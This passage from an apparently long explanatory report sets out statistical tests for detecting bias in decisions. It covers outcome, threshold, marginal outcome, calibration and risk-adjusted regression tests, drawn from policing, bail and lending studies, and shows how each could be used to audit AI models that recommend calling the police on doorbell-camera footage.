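*Bias at the Borderline*, from July 2026, adapted the robust test to decisions by ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes rejected submissions public as well as accepted ones. It focused on 10,416 papers with borderline review scores. At equal scores, the conference accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than papers with one. If the conference had held the papers without such an author to a higher standard, those it accepted should have done better afterwards. They instead received fewer citations than the other accepted papers, so the test gave no evidence of a higher standard.

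Papers from outside Western, rich and democratic countries showed the opposite pattern. Accepted papers from these countries received more citations, so an ordinary outcome test would have suggested discrimination. But at equal scores the conference accepted them slightly more often, so the robust test found no discrimination. Across 27 comparisons of outcomes, no result met both requirements.

The audit doesn't rule out every kind of bias. The gap for less prestigious institutions was 3.4 points when a preprint had revealed the authors' identities before the decision, and 0.2 points otherwise. The people deciding may have used the institution as a clue to quality, which would be statistical discrimination. An outcome test doesn't detect that if the clue is accurate.

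The researchers describe their method as only inspired by the robust test, partly because they compared acceptance rates after controlling for review scores, while the theorem covers raw rates. They also estimated how far the test's main condition would have to fail before their conclusion could change. The scores would need to be about 15 times as informative for one group as for the other, and the estimated ratio was 1.01. They call this measure heuristic, but a similar figure would be useful in an audit of police calls, where footage may well be clearer in some places than in others.

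### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues take a more ambitious approach and estimate the thresholds themselves. Their *threshold test* rests on a simple model of a traffic stop:

1. The officer looks at the driver and estimates the probability *p* that the driver has contraband. Across drivers of one race in one police department, *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Each curve has a mean and a number that describes how spread out it is.
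2. The officer searches the driver if *p* is above the threshold for that race in that department.
3. A search finds contraband with probability *p*.

Each race in each department has three unknowns (the mean, the spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates, the search rate and the hit rate, so many combinations of the unknowns would fit. To reduce the number of unknowns, Simoiu and colleagues build each mean by adding a race effect to a department effect on the log-odds scale, and treat the spread in a similar way. With *R* races and *D* departments, this leaves 2(*D* + *R* − 1) unknowns for the curves and *D* × *R* for the thresholds, compared with 2*DR* observed rates. For four races and 100 departments, that makes 606 unknowns and 800 observed rates.

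The test simplifies its model by assuming that race shifts the risk distribution in the same way in every department. It also uses Bayesian statistics to pull estimates for departments with few stops towards the average.

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014:

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% credible interval) |
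|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

Police searched Black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers and found contraband less often, so the robust outcome test would indicate discrimination against both groups, as the threshold test does. Police searched Asian drivers less often than white drivers, and the estimated search thresholds for the two groups are close, although the hit rate alone suggests discrimination against Asian drivers.

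The threshold test is most useful where the simpler tests conflict. In 57 departments, search rates and hit rates both indicated bias against Black drivers, and in one department both indicated bias against white drivers. In the other 42, the two measures gave conflicting results, so the robust test would be inconclusive. The threshold test found a lower threshold for Black drivers in nearly every department.

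Raleigh is one of the 42. Its hit rate was higher for Black drivers than for white drivers, but its estimated threshold was lower. The explanation, according to the test's estimates, is that Black drivers were about four times as likely as white drivers to have a risk above 20%. Simoiu and colleagues also cite Raleigh's Hispanic drivers as support. Police searched them more often than white drivers (3% against 2%) and less successfully (11% against 13%). All the tests suggest bias against Hispanic drivers, so the apparent bias against white drivers relative to Black drivers looks like the anomaly. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't confirm the estimated risk distributions.

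*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) draws on more than 60 million state patrol stops from 20 states and finds a similar pattern nationally. Searches of white and Black drivers both found contraband 28% of the time, compared with 22% for Hispanic drivers, so an outcome test would suggest bias only against Hispanic drivers. The threshold test, which used data on about 470,000 searches in nine states, estimated thresholds of 20% for white drivers, 16% for Black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers. The researchers think a small number of Black drivers who were very likely to be carrying contraband raised the overall hit rate for Black drivers.

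### How far to trust the estimated thresholds

Gaebler and Goel object that the estimates are sensitive to the form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them. For example, the two pairs of curves described earlier produce identical search and hit rates with opposite biases, so the threshold test can distinguish between them only through its added assumptions.

There is some evidence that the results don't depend heavily on the choice of curve. Pierson and colleagues developed a faster version of the test that replaced the beta distribution with another family of curves, and they applied both versions to frisks in New York City. The thresholds from the two versions had a correlation of 0.95, and both versions suggested bias against Black and Hispanic pedestrians. But this is a weak check, because the new curves can approximate many beta distributions fairly closely. Both versions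 also assume that group differences in risk follow the same pattern in every location.

Simoiu and colleagues ran several checks. They let thresholds vary randomly between stops, and the racial gaps persisted. When they replaced race with the day of the week, they found little difference, as expected. When they counted only searches that required probable cause, the estimated thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers were still lower, but the size of the gap depends on which searches are counted.

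A lower threshold could look like discrimination even when there is a legitimate reason for it. Officers might search on weaker evidence when they suspect a more serious crime, and the North Carolina data don't record what they suspected. A camera model could similarly require less evidence for a possible home burglary than for a possible parcel theft. If attempted burglaries are more common in one neighbourhood's videos, the model's average threshold there will be lower even if it treats each type of crime the same way everywhere.

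### Estimating thresholds for the three models

Unlike traffic data, the Ring sample includes annotators' labels for the videos on which the model made no call, so the base rate is known. That leaves two unknowns and two observed rates for each kind of neighbourhood, which lets an auditor estimate a threshold without data from many cities.

The faster test's curves make the calculation simple. They assume that each video gives the model a signal of how suspicious it looks. The signals follow one bell curve for crime-free videos and another of the same width, further to the right, for crime videos. For Gemini in majority-white neighbourhoods:

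1. It recommended a call on 38.1% of crime-free videos, so its cutoff is 0.30 standard deviations above the centre of their curve.
2. It recommended a call on 64.7% of crime videos, so its cutoff is 0.38 standard deviations below the centre of theirs. The distance between the centres, *δ*, is therefore 0.68.
3. At a cutoff *x*, the crime curve is exp(*δx* − *δ*²/2) times as high as the crime-free curve. Here that is about 0.97.
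4. The sample has 516 answers about crime videos and 1,092 about crime-free ones, so the odds of a crime are 0.47. Multiplying by 0.97 gives odds of 0.46 at the cutoff, or a threshold of 32%.

There is also a check that needs no assumed curve. If the model follows a threshold, every video it calls on has a risk above the threshold and every other video has a risk below it. The threshold must therefore lie between the share of crimes among the uncalled videos and the hit rate. The table gives this range in brackets:

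| | Majority-white | Majority-minority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (answered only) | 40% (19–52%) | 55% (31–68%) |
| Gemini | 32% (21–45%) | 50% (43–56%) |
| Claude | 33% (30–35%) | 49% (49–49%) |

The estimated thresholds are lower in majority-white neighbourhoods for all three models, but we can't safely conclude that the models require less evidence there. Claude's calls were almost unrelated to crime, and its estimated thresholds are 33% and 49%, close to the base rates of 32% and 49%. A model that called at random would get thresholds equal to the base rates, because the videos it called on would be no more likely to involve a crime than the others. Gemini separated crimes from harmless visits only a little better than Claude did, so its estimates are also close to the base rates.

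GPT-4 did respond to crime, but its ranges overlap widely and its calls come from only about 52 videos. Its error rates were also similar in the two kinds of neighbourhood, so the gap between its estimated thresholds again comes mostly from the base rates.

The threshold test assumes that the decision-maker estimates risk accurately within each group. But the models' estimates didn't account for the fact that posted videos from majority-minority neighbourhoods showed crimes more often, a difference that may partly reflect what residents chose to share. If a model treats identical-looking clips from two neighbourhoods the same way, but such clips show a crime more often in one, the test will estimate a lower threshold for the other. An auditor could call this a double standard relative to the actual risk, but it isn't evidence that the model treated similar footage differently.

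### What the test would need from many cities

A company running a real system probably won't label the videos that produced no call. Without those labels, the base rate is unknown, so the auditor needs to use the original threshold test with data from many places.

That version needs at least three groups, because two skin-tone groups and *D* cities give 4*D* + 2 unknowns but only 4*D* observed rates. With three groups and five or more cities, there are more observed rates than unknowns. An auditor could use light, medium and dark skin, or majority-white, majority-Black and majority-Latino neighbourhoods. Each group in each city would need enough calls with known outcomes to give a reasonably precise hit rate, and the cities would have to differ in their call and hit rates.

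The task might be easier with AI models because a company may run the same model with the same prompt everywhere, whereas police departments set their own practices. If the auditor assumes that each group's threshold is the same in every city, two groups and three cities give 10 unknowns and 12 observed rates. The Ring sample covers three metropolitan areas, which is just enough, but Jain and colleagues don't publish the calls separately for each area and group. The thresholds may also differ between cities if the model responds to visual differences between them.

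If a company keeps records only of the calls, even the call rates are unknown. Pierson and colleagues had this problem with police stops in New York, because nobody recorded the pedestrians whom officers didn't stop. They used census data to estimate whom officers encountered, then checked the result by halving and doubling the white share of that population. The estimated thresholds stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for white pedestrians and between 0.8% and 1.2% for Black pedestrians. For doorbell cameras, an area's residents may differ from the people who come to the door, since couriers and salespeople often live elsewhere.

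### Comparing several models with each other

Anwar and Fang (2006), in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, compare officers of different races, so they don't need to estimate risk distributions. If white officers search white drivers more often than Black officers do, they may have a lower threshold for searching everyone, and they should then also search Black drivers more often than Black officers do. If they search Black drivers less often instead, at least one group of officers applies different standards to drivers of different races. If each group of officers applies one standard to all drivers, the group that searches less often should also have the higher hit rate for drivers of every race.

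Anwar and Fang found clear evidence in Florida data that troopers of different races searched differently, but no evidence that some were more prejudiced than others. They describe the test as a partial solution to infra-marginality.

An auditor could apply the test to AI models instead of officers, though Anwar and Fang did not design it for that. Suppose model X recommends calling the police on 30% of videos from neighbourhood A and 50% from neighbourhood B, while model Y does so on 40% from each. X requires stronger evidence than Y in A and weaker evidence in B, so at least one model must be using different thresholds for the two neighbourhoods. But the test can't identify which one. It detects only relative bias, so it finds nothing if both models are biased to the same degree. That is a serious limitation for models trained on similar data. In the Ring study's regressions, for instance,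 the neighbourhood effect had the same sign for all three models.

Gemini and Claude answered questions about the same 928 videos, so their counts are comparable. Gemini made more calls in majority-white neighbourhoods (750 against 705) and slightly more in majority-minority ones (534 against 532). It also had the higher hit rate in both. Because the two models rank in the same order in both kinds of neighbourhood, the comparison gives no sign of relative bias, although the two-call difference could easily have been reversed. GPT-4 should be left out of this comparison because it refused to answer about most of the videos.

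The test also assumes that all the decision-makers see the same signals and differ only in their thresholds. Gemini and Claude received the same frames but clearly interpreted them differently. In majority-white neighbourhoods, Gemini made 45 more calls than Claude, and 87 more of its calls were justified. A lower threshold alone can't explain this, because 45 extra calls can add at most 45 justified ones. Jain and colleagues found that the two models gave different types of answer (yes, no or ambiguous) in 65% of cases. The published counts imply that this figure would be about 69% if the models' answers were unrelated.

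*An Absolute Test of Racial Prejudice* (2022) offers a way around the limitation to relative bias. It plots how much each officer searches against what those searches find. As officers search more, each extra search tends to find less, and the slope of the curve shows how much evidence an officer requires before searching. The analyst can compare these slopes between groups of drivers.

For an AI model, the auditor could vary the prompt instead of the officer. Suppose a cautious prompt leads to 20 calls per 100 videos, 14 of them justified, and a less cautious one leads to 30 calls, 17 of them justified. Three of the ten extra calls are justified, so the model's threshold is somewhere around 30%. If the same two prompts give a figure of 50% in another neighbourhood, that suggests a double standard. This test works only if the prompts change how readily the model recommends a call without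 changing how it ranks the videos by risk. The home-camera benchmarks described earlier suggest that this is hard, because a new prompt can also make a model better at recognising what happened.

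## Testing borderline calls with the model's own scores

Becker's argument is about marginal calls, the ones a model only just makes, but a hit rate averages over all calls. Tests that combine call rates with hit rates try to solve this problem with group totals. An auditor who could pick out the marginal calls could more simply compare what share of them were justified in each group. Economists call this a marginal outcome test. It is hard to run on human decisions because judges and police officers don't record which cases were close.

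### Finding marginal cases in bail hearings

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, found marginal cases by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. US bail judges decide whether defendants can go free until trial. They are supposed to release most defendants while limiting the risk that they commit a new crime or miss a court date. In Miami and Philadelphia, judges are assigned to cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

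Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 white defendants, and police rearrest 12 of them before trial. A lenient judge releases 70 of 100 similar white defendants, and police rearrest 15. The lenient judge's ten extra releases led to three extra rearrests, so the marginal white defendants had a rearrest risk of about 30%. If the same two judges release 50 and 60 of 100 Black defendants, and police rearrest 10 and 11 of them, the marginal Black defendants had a risk of only 10%. The judges therefore held Black defendants to a stricter standard. Release is a benefit, like a loan, so a better record among a group's marginal members suggests bias against that group.

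Arnold and colleagues did this for many judges at once. They found that marginal white defendants were more likely to be rearrested than marginal Black defendants, by 22.2 percentage points using one statistical method and 23.1 using another. A comparison of all released defendants had suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants. The tests by Knowles and colleagues and by Anwar and Fang found no bias in the same data.

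The method assumes that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a stricter judge would release. This may not hold, because some judges are probably better than others at recognising risky defendants. Police may also be quicker to rearrest Black defendants who commit a new crime. In that case, if judges care about crimes rather than arrests, the true bias would be larger than the estimate.

Arnold and colleagues suspect that the judges' bias came from inaccurate stereotypes rather than hostility. Black and white judges both showed the bias, and it was greatest among the least experienced part-time judges.

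### Does a gap between marginal cases prove bias?

In *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) argue that the test can mislead even if the analyst measures the marginal outcomes perfectly, because a judge's threshold may depend on things other than race.

For example, suppose a judge tolerates less risk from defendants with longer records, accepting up to 50% minus 5 points for each previous arrest, whatever the defendant's race. Suppose also that each previous arrest adds 5 points to a defendant's risk, starting from 20% for white defendants and 10% for Black defendants. The marginal white defendant then has three previous arrests and a risk of 35%, while the marginal Black defendant has four and a risk of 30%. The test would suggest bias against Black defendants, although the judge applies the same rule to everyone.

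A model that requires less evidence for a possible break-in than for a possible theft could fail the test in the same way.

Canay and colleagues show that the test works if the threshold depends only on who the judge is and on the defendant's race. The gap in marginal outcomes then equals the gap in thresholds. This is a strong assumption for bail, because it rules out judges who consider whether a defendant would lose a job or who react to how a defendant speaks.

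Arnold and colleagues responded in an unpublished correction by changing their definition of bias. The new definition compares the thresholds that the judge applies to the marginal white defendant and the marginal Black defendant, even if the two have different records. Canay and colleagues object that this definition can label a judge biased even when the judge's threshold doesn't depend on race, as in the example.

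Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends the test with a different definition. A judge is unbiased if the decisions look as though the judge predicted risk accurately, from race and some other information, and applied one threshold to everyone. Any other pattern counts as racial bias, whether it comes from hostility, stereotypes or an aim outside the judge's legal task. A judge whose marginal outcomes differ by race is biased under this definition, so it classifies the judge in the example as biased, while Canay and colleagues' definition does not.

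Hull's main criticism is that Canay and colleagues need to specify everything the judge knew. Suppose a judge overlooks part of a defendant's file but predicts risk accurately from the rest and applies one threshold. That threshold would seem to vary from defendant to defendant when measured against the full file, so Canay and colleagues would call the test uninformative. In Hull's framework, the judge passes the test, which seems the better answer.

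Hull suggests a second check. If a judge ranks defendants by an accurate estimate of risk, each further group released should be riskier than the last. If it isn't, the judge has mistaken beliefs or is pursuing some other aim, even if marginal outcomes are equal across races. Hull cites a study of Texas traffic stops in which state troopers seemed to search drivers almost at random, given the recorded information, but searched minority drivers more often. The marginal outcome test didn't detect a problem, but the second check would have, because the troopers' hit rates didn't depend on how many drivers they searched.

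### Three ways to get a score

An auditor of an AI model doesn't need randomly assigned judges, because they can run the model on every video and get a score for how close it came to recommending a call. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues, 2023) extends the logic of marginal outcome tests to cases where the analyst has such scores.

One possible score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A language model writes in small units of text called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the prompt asks for a one-word answer, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 42% and "no" 28%, with the rest spread over hedges and refusals. The score is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.28), or 0.60. This method takes only one run and gives a finely graded score. But some companies don't reveal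 these probabilities. Many newer models also write out their reasoning first, and by the time they reach the answer, the probability of "yes" is often close to 0 or 1.

The auditor could instead ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. This works with any model whose answers vary between runs, but it needs a lot of runs. With the three runs per question in the Ring study, the score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Gemini, the least consistent model, gave differing answers in under 10% of cases, so at most about 92 of its 928 videos would score 1/3 or 2/3. The rest would score 0 or 1, the same as a plain yes-or-no answer.

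If a model's true share of "yes" answers for a video is 50%, its score from three runs has a standard error of 29 percentage points. With 100 runs, the standard error falls to 5 points, but 100 runs for each of 928 videos would take 92,800 queries. Running every video ten times and then repeating only those with mixed answers would take fewer queries. A video with a true share of 60% would give ten identical answers less than 1% of the time, so this method would miss few borderline cases.

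The last option is to ask the model for a number, such as the probability from 0 to 100 that the police should be called. This needs one run and no special access. However, models tend to choose round numbers, so a narrow range of scores might contain many videos or none. The number may also be only weakly related to the model's yes-or-no answers. Gemini often recommended calling the police without saying that a crime was happening, so a stated probability of *crime* could be a poor guide to its recommendations. The auditor should check that videos with higher numbers also get more "yes" answers.

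If a product already compares a score with a cut-off, the auditor should use that score. Otherwise, the best choice is probably the probability of "yes" for a model that answers directly, and repeated runs for one that reasons first. If neither is available, the auditor can ask the model to state a probability.

The test only requires that a score rank the videos by how readily the model recommends calling the police. None of these scores is the same as risk, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of such videos show a crime.

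### Comparing hit rates just above the cut-off

The test itself takes four steps:

1. Choose the cut-off before looking at any outcomes. If the model gives whichever answer is more probable, the cut-off for the probability of "yes" is 0.50.
2. Take the calls in a narrow band above it, for example those with scores from 0.50 to 0.60.
3. Compare the hit rates of these calls between groups.
4. Repeat the comparison with narrower and wider bands.

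In an invented example, a model makes 300 calls in each of two neighbourhoods. In neighbourhood A, 90 calls are justified, compared with 165 in neighbourhood B:

| Score | Justified calls in A | Justified calls in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.60 | 12 of 60 (20%) | 13 of 62 (21%) |
| 0.60–0.90 | 45 of 202 (22%) | 20 of 86 (23%) |
| 0.90–1.00 | 33 of 38 (87%) | 132 of 152 (87%) |
| All calls | 90 of 300 (30%) | 165 of 300 (55%) |

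The hit rates just above the cut-off are almost equal in A and B, so there is no sign of a double standard. An ordinary outcome test would still suggest that the model acts on much weaker evidence in A, but the overall gap in hit rates arises because B has four times as many videos with scores above 0.90, most of which show obvious crimes.

A wide band includes more calls, but it can bring back infra-marginality. In the example, a band from 0.50 to 0.90 would still give 22% in both neighbourhoods, but one from 0.50 to 1.00 would include every call and show the full gap of 25 points. A narrow band contains few calls, so chance matters more. The difference between 12 of 60 and 13 of 62 is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −13 to +15. To detect a gap of 5 points reliably, the auditor would need about 1,000 calls in the band from each neighbourhood. A fifth of all calls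 fall in the band here, so the auditor would need about 5,000 calls from each neighbourhood in total.

Scores can also differ between groups within a band. If A's scores were mostly near 0.50 and B's near 0.60, B could have a higher hit rate for that reason alone. In ranked lists, such as search results, Korevaar and colleagues compared items from different groups that had nearly the same score and appeared in the same list. An auditor of police calls could similarly pair each call in A with one in B that has nearly the same score and was recorded at a similar time of day.

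The auditor should also apply Hull's second check, which is whether the hit rate rises with the score. In the table, it does in both neighbourhoods. If it didn't, the score wouldn't be ranking videos by risk, and the calls just above the cut-off wouldn't be the ones with the weakest evidence.

### When one cut-off gives different hit rates

Suppose instead that 12 of 60 calls in the band (20%) were justified in A and 25 of 62 (40%) in B. If a police officer had made these calls, Becker would conclude that the officer needed less evidence in A. But the model uses the same cut-off of 0.50 in both neighbourhoods, so it has no separate threshold for A. The gap means that the same score corresponds to a risk of 20% in A and 40% in B. Statisticians call such a score *miscalibrated* between the groups.

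Hull shows that this is always true for a decision that depends on one cut-off. If the model makes a call whenever its score *s* is at least *t*, the marginal outcome test measures

P(crime | *s* = *t*, A) − P(crime | *s* = *t*, B),

which is also the definition of the calibration gap at *t*. Checking the marginal calls of such a model for bias and checking whether its score is calibrated at the cut-off are therefore the same calculation.

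People disagree about whether a calibration gap is bias. One argument against calling it bias also applies to the threshold test. The model may treat identical footage the same way, while clips that look alike show a crime more often in B. This wouldn't be bias under the definition of Canay and colleagues, which compares people who are alike in everything except race.

The opposing argument is that the cause doesn't matter to the people affected. Harmless visitors in A would face a police visit on evidence that wouldn't be enough in B. Hull's definition and the one used in the bail study both cover mistaken beliefs as well as hostility. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) notes that an algorithm typically has no racial animus, but biased training data can make it act as if it subtracted a fixed penalty from one group's scores.

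Roth and colleagues found a calibration gap in a LinkedIn algorithm that decides which users to notify about a job. They ranked users by the algorithm's score. When a woman ranked just above a man, the man had the better outcome on average. The researchers used the scores to confirm that the algorithm underestimated men relative to women.

It seems reasonable to describe a calibration gap as bias if the question is who has to put up with needless police visits. The auditor could describe the same calls as the result of one threshold on a miscalibrated score, or of two thresholds, 20% and 40%, on the actual risk. But the gap alone doesn't show that the model reacts to race or to the neighbourhood. The auditor would need to find out why the score is wrong, because the remedy for biased training data may not work for an unrepresentative sample of videos.

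Equal hit rates in the band don't rule out all unequal treatment. Hull notes that a decision-maker with no bias at the margin will generally still treat equally deserving people differently on average. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) develops a broader measure that includes this effect. By that measure, judges' decisions accounted for two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City, and differences in risk accounted for the rest.

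### A miscalibrated score in lending

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, the December 2025 audit of an online lender, shows how miscalibration can arise in practice. The lender approved and priced loans automatically, without using race or gender. The audit covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with race and gender inferred from borrowers' names and locations.

Loans to Black borrowers earned the lender 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3%, and loans to women earned 9.1%. By Becker's logic, the lender was favouring Black borrowers and men by charging them too little for their risk.

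The researchers considered two other explanations for the gaps. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so lower risk could have explained a group's lower profitability, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups. Shopping around for better offers was also unlikely to be the reason, because the gaps remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for.

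The lender didn't share its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same information, which excluded race and gender. It underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. Adding race and gender removed the miscalibration. Using the new model would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised it for women by 1.5 points. But US lenders may not base decisions on race or gender, so the law prohibits the most direct way to correct a gap that may itself be unlawful.

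A camera company could face a similar choice. To equalise hit rates at the cut-off, it might have to give its model the person's skin tone or the neighbourhood's racial makeup, and many people would object to that more than to the original gap. In some cases, it could instead improve the score with better evidence, such as sharper night footage.

The lending researchers also found a way to check a hidden score from outside. The lender charged higher interest to borrowers it considered riskier, so the interest rate could stand in for the score. At the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. If a camera system labels its alerts "low", "medium" or "high" priority but keeps the score secret, an auditor could similarly compare hit rates between groups within each label, although some infra-marginality would remain because the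 labels are coarse.

### Comparing calls at equal risk

The band test compares how often equally scored videos show a crime. An auditor can also ask how often the model recommends a call for videos that are equally likely to show a crime. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) developed a method for this, *risk-adjusted regression*, in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*.

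When used to test for bias, ordinary regressions can control for too much as well as too little. In 1971, the US Supreme Court ruled against the Duke Power Company, which required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black workers and had little to do with doing the job well. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shown a smaller racial gap, because it would have compared graduates only with other graduates. Similarly, suppose a model recommends more calls for houses with barred windows, although the bars don't predict crime. If such houses are more common in majority-minority neighbourhoods, a regression that controls for barred windows would hide the burden on those neighbourhoods.

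Risk-adjusted regression uses all this information only to estimate risk. For police calls, the steps would be:

1. Estimate each video's risk from everything available, including the group.
2. Compare call rates between groups, controlling only for this estimated risk.
3. Test how far a clue missing from the data could change the result.

The second step fits an equation such as

log odds of a call = *g*(risk) + *θ* × (1 if the video is from B, otherwise 0),

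where *g* is a flexible curve. If the model calls the police on 40% of A's videos with a risk of 30%, and on 50% of B's videos with the same risk, the odds are 0.67 and 1. The odds ratio is 1.5, and *θ* is its logarithm.

Jung and colleagues used data on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white, 57% of the Black and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians they stopped. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians, but only 1.2 times as high after controlling for everything recorded before the frisk.

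To find out which figure to trust, the researchers used these data to simulate frisk decisions that ignored race but depended on circumstances that didn't closely track the risk of a weapon. At equal risk, the true odds of a simulated frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. The regression with all the controls showed almost no difference, while the risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true odds. In the real data, the gaps were also substantially larger after adjusting for risk than with all the controls.

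An auditor of an AI model can have annotators label every video, whereas Jung and colleagues had outcomes only for the pedestrians whom officers frisked. But the auditor couldn't use the Ring study's activity labels to estimate risk, because those labels already determine which videos count as crimes. The auditor would have to use other details, such as the time of day, what the person carried and how they approached the house.

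The band test and risk-adjusted regression can disagree, particularly if a model's calls are only weakly related to crime. In the Ring study, Claude's true- and false-positive rates were similar in the two kinds of neighbourhood, so risk-adjusted regression, which compares cases at equal risk, would probably find little difference. But if Claude's score were as weakly related to crime as its calls, the hit rates in any band would be close to the base rates, and the band test would show a gap of about 17 points.

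## Changing only skin tone or location to find what hit rates miss

Every test so far compares a model's calls with what the videos show. A model that uses skin tone as an accurate clue to risk can pass all of them, even though it calls the police on some people and not on others who do the same thing. An auditor can detect this by changing only the person's skin tone and checking whether the model's answer changes.

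### How a model can use skin tone and still pass

Suppose a model makes a call whenever it estimates the risk at 40% or more. It receives 100 videos of light-skinned people and 100 of dark-skinned people, and both groups do the same things equally often. But in these videos, two ambiguous actions turn out to be part of a crime more often when the person has dark skin, and the model's risk estimates reflect this:

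| What the person does | Videos in each group | Risk, light-skinned | Risk, dark-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the door | 50 | 2% | 2% |
| Looks through a window | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| Tries the door handle | 20 | 40% | 60% |
| Forces the door | 10 | 90% | 90% |

The model makes 30 calls about light-skinned people, 17 of them justified (57%), and 50 calls about dark-skinned people, 29 of them justified (58%). The marginal calls concern door handles for light-skinned people and windows for dark-skinned people, and 40% are justified in each group, so the model passes the marginal outcome test. The robust outcome test is inconclusive because the group with more calls also has the slightly higher hit rate. Risk-adjusted regression would find no disparity either, because the model treats people with equal risk equally.

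Yet the AI always calls the police on a dark-skinned person who looks through a window and never on a light-skinned person who does the same. Of the 20 dark-skinned people who look through a window, 12 are harmless. This is statistical discrimination, because the threshold for calling is 40% for both groups.

The same arithmetic applies to signs of a poor area. In the Ring sample, videos from majority-minority neighbourhoods showed crimes more often. A model that recognised the type of neighbourhood from the houses and adjusted its estimates correctly could pass a marginal test on these videos, even if the difference in how often they showed crimes came entirely from what residents chose to post.

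*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a more extreme case based on redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. A lender can discriminate by judging applicants by the average for their area instead of their own records, and its risk scores will still be calibrated. Suppose that 45% of videos from one area and 30% from another show a crime. A model that used only these averages, with a threshold of 40%, would call the police on everyone in the first area and nobody in the second. Its score for the first area would still be calibrated, because 45% of the calls there would be justified.

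### Is it bias if the clue is accurate?

US law often treats statistical discrimination as discrimination. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues explain in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that the ban on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, covers both taste-based and statistical discrimination. For example, an employer may not penalise women even if it has convincing figures showing that they leave the workforce more often than men. A report from the US National Academies classes racial profiling by police as an example of statistical discrimination. It is less clear which of these rules would cover a private camera company whose model advises a homeowner.

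There is also a moral objection that doesn't depend on the law. The 12 harmless people at the window face a police visit because of what other people with a similar skin tone did, and they would have avoided it if their own skin tone had been different.

Becker himself disagreed in a debate with the judge Richard Posner on their shared blog. In *Is Ethnic and other Profiling Discrimination?*, Becker (2005) pointed out that insurers charge young unmarried men more because they have more accidents on average. Few people object, although careful young men pay more too. He thought security staff could use ethnicity or religion in the same way if it helped them prevent crime efficiently. He accepted that this was unfair to innocent members of the profiled group and suggested compensating them.

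One of his examples was about calling the police. He worked weekends in a locked university building and judged whether the people he saw belonged there, which he said might depend on their age, race or other group characteristics. He added, "I have called the police on more than one occasion". He argued that without any profiling, he would have to call about everyone he saw.

Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often searches of each group find something, to distinguish efficient profiling from prejudice. So on his view, the test is right to pass the model in the example. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) defends a related philosophical position, that whether a decision procedure is fair depends on whether its thresholds are appropriate. On this account, calibration is necessary but not sufficient, because a procedure can also be unfair if it is unjustifiably inaccurate.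 That would rule out the model that judges everyone by the average for their area.

Posner agreed that profiling on a relevant characteristic doesn't have to involve bias, but he doubted it would achieve much. If police concentrate on drug couriers from one group, for example, couriers from other groups will replace them. He also thought citizens intensely resent being singled out for their race or religion. Becker replied that criminals can't usually be replaced so easily.

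Becker's argument seems weaker for a camera model than for a professor who glimpses a stranger in a corridor. The model can judge people by what they do on the video, so skin tone helps only if it still predicts crime among people who do the same thing. The Ring study offers no evidence of this. The argument is stronger for neighbourhoods, where the base rates differed.

However, a model that uses group membership can sometimes be fairer. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Only an algorithm that knows students' race can learn that those students do better at college than their letters suggest. Similarly, a model might learn that dim footage makes dark-skinned people's hand movements look more suspicious than they are, and correct for it. A rule against any use of skin tone would forbid that correction.

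*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues that it is generally impossible to eliminate both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Its example is a fire department that ignored the results of a promotion exam because using them would have meant promoting no Black firefighters. Twenty firefighters argued that ignoring the results was disparate treatment, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2009.

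### How minimal pairs work

A *minimal pair* is two inputs that are identical except for one feature. An auditor can test a model on such a pair by changing the feature and running the model again. Kleinberg and colleagues see this as an advantage of algorithms in discrimination cases, because a court can't meaningfully ask a human manager what would have happened if an applicant had been of another race.

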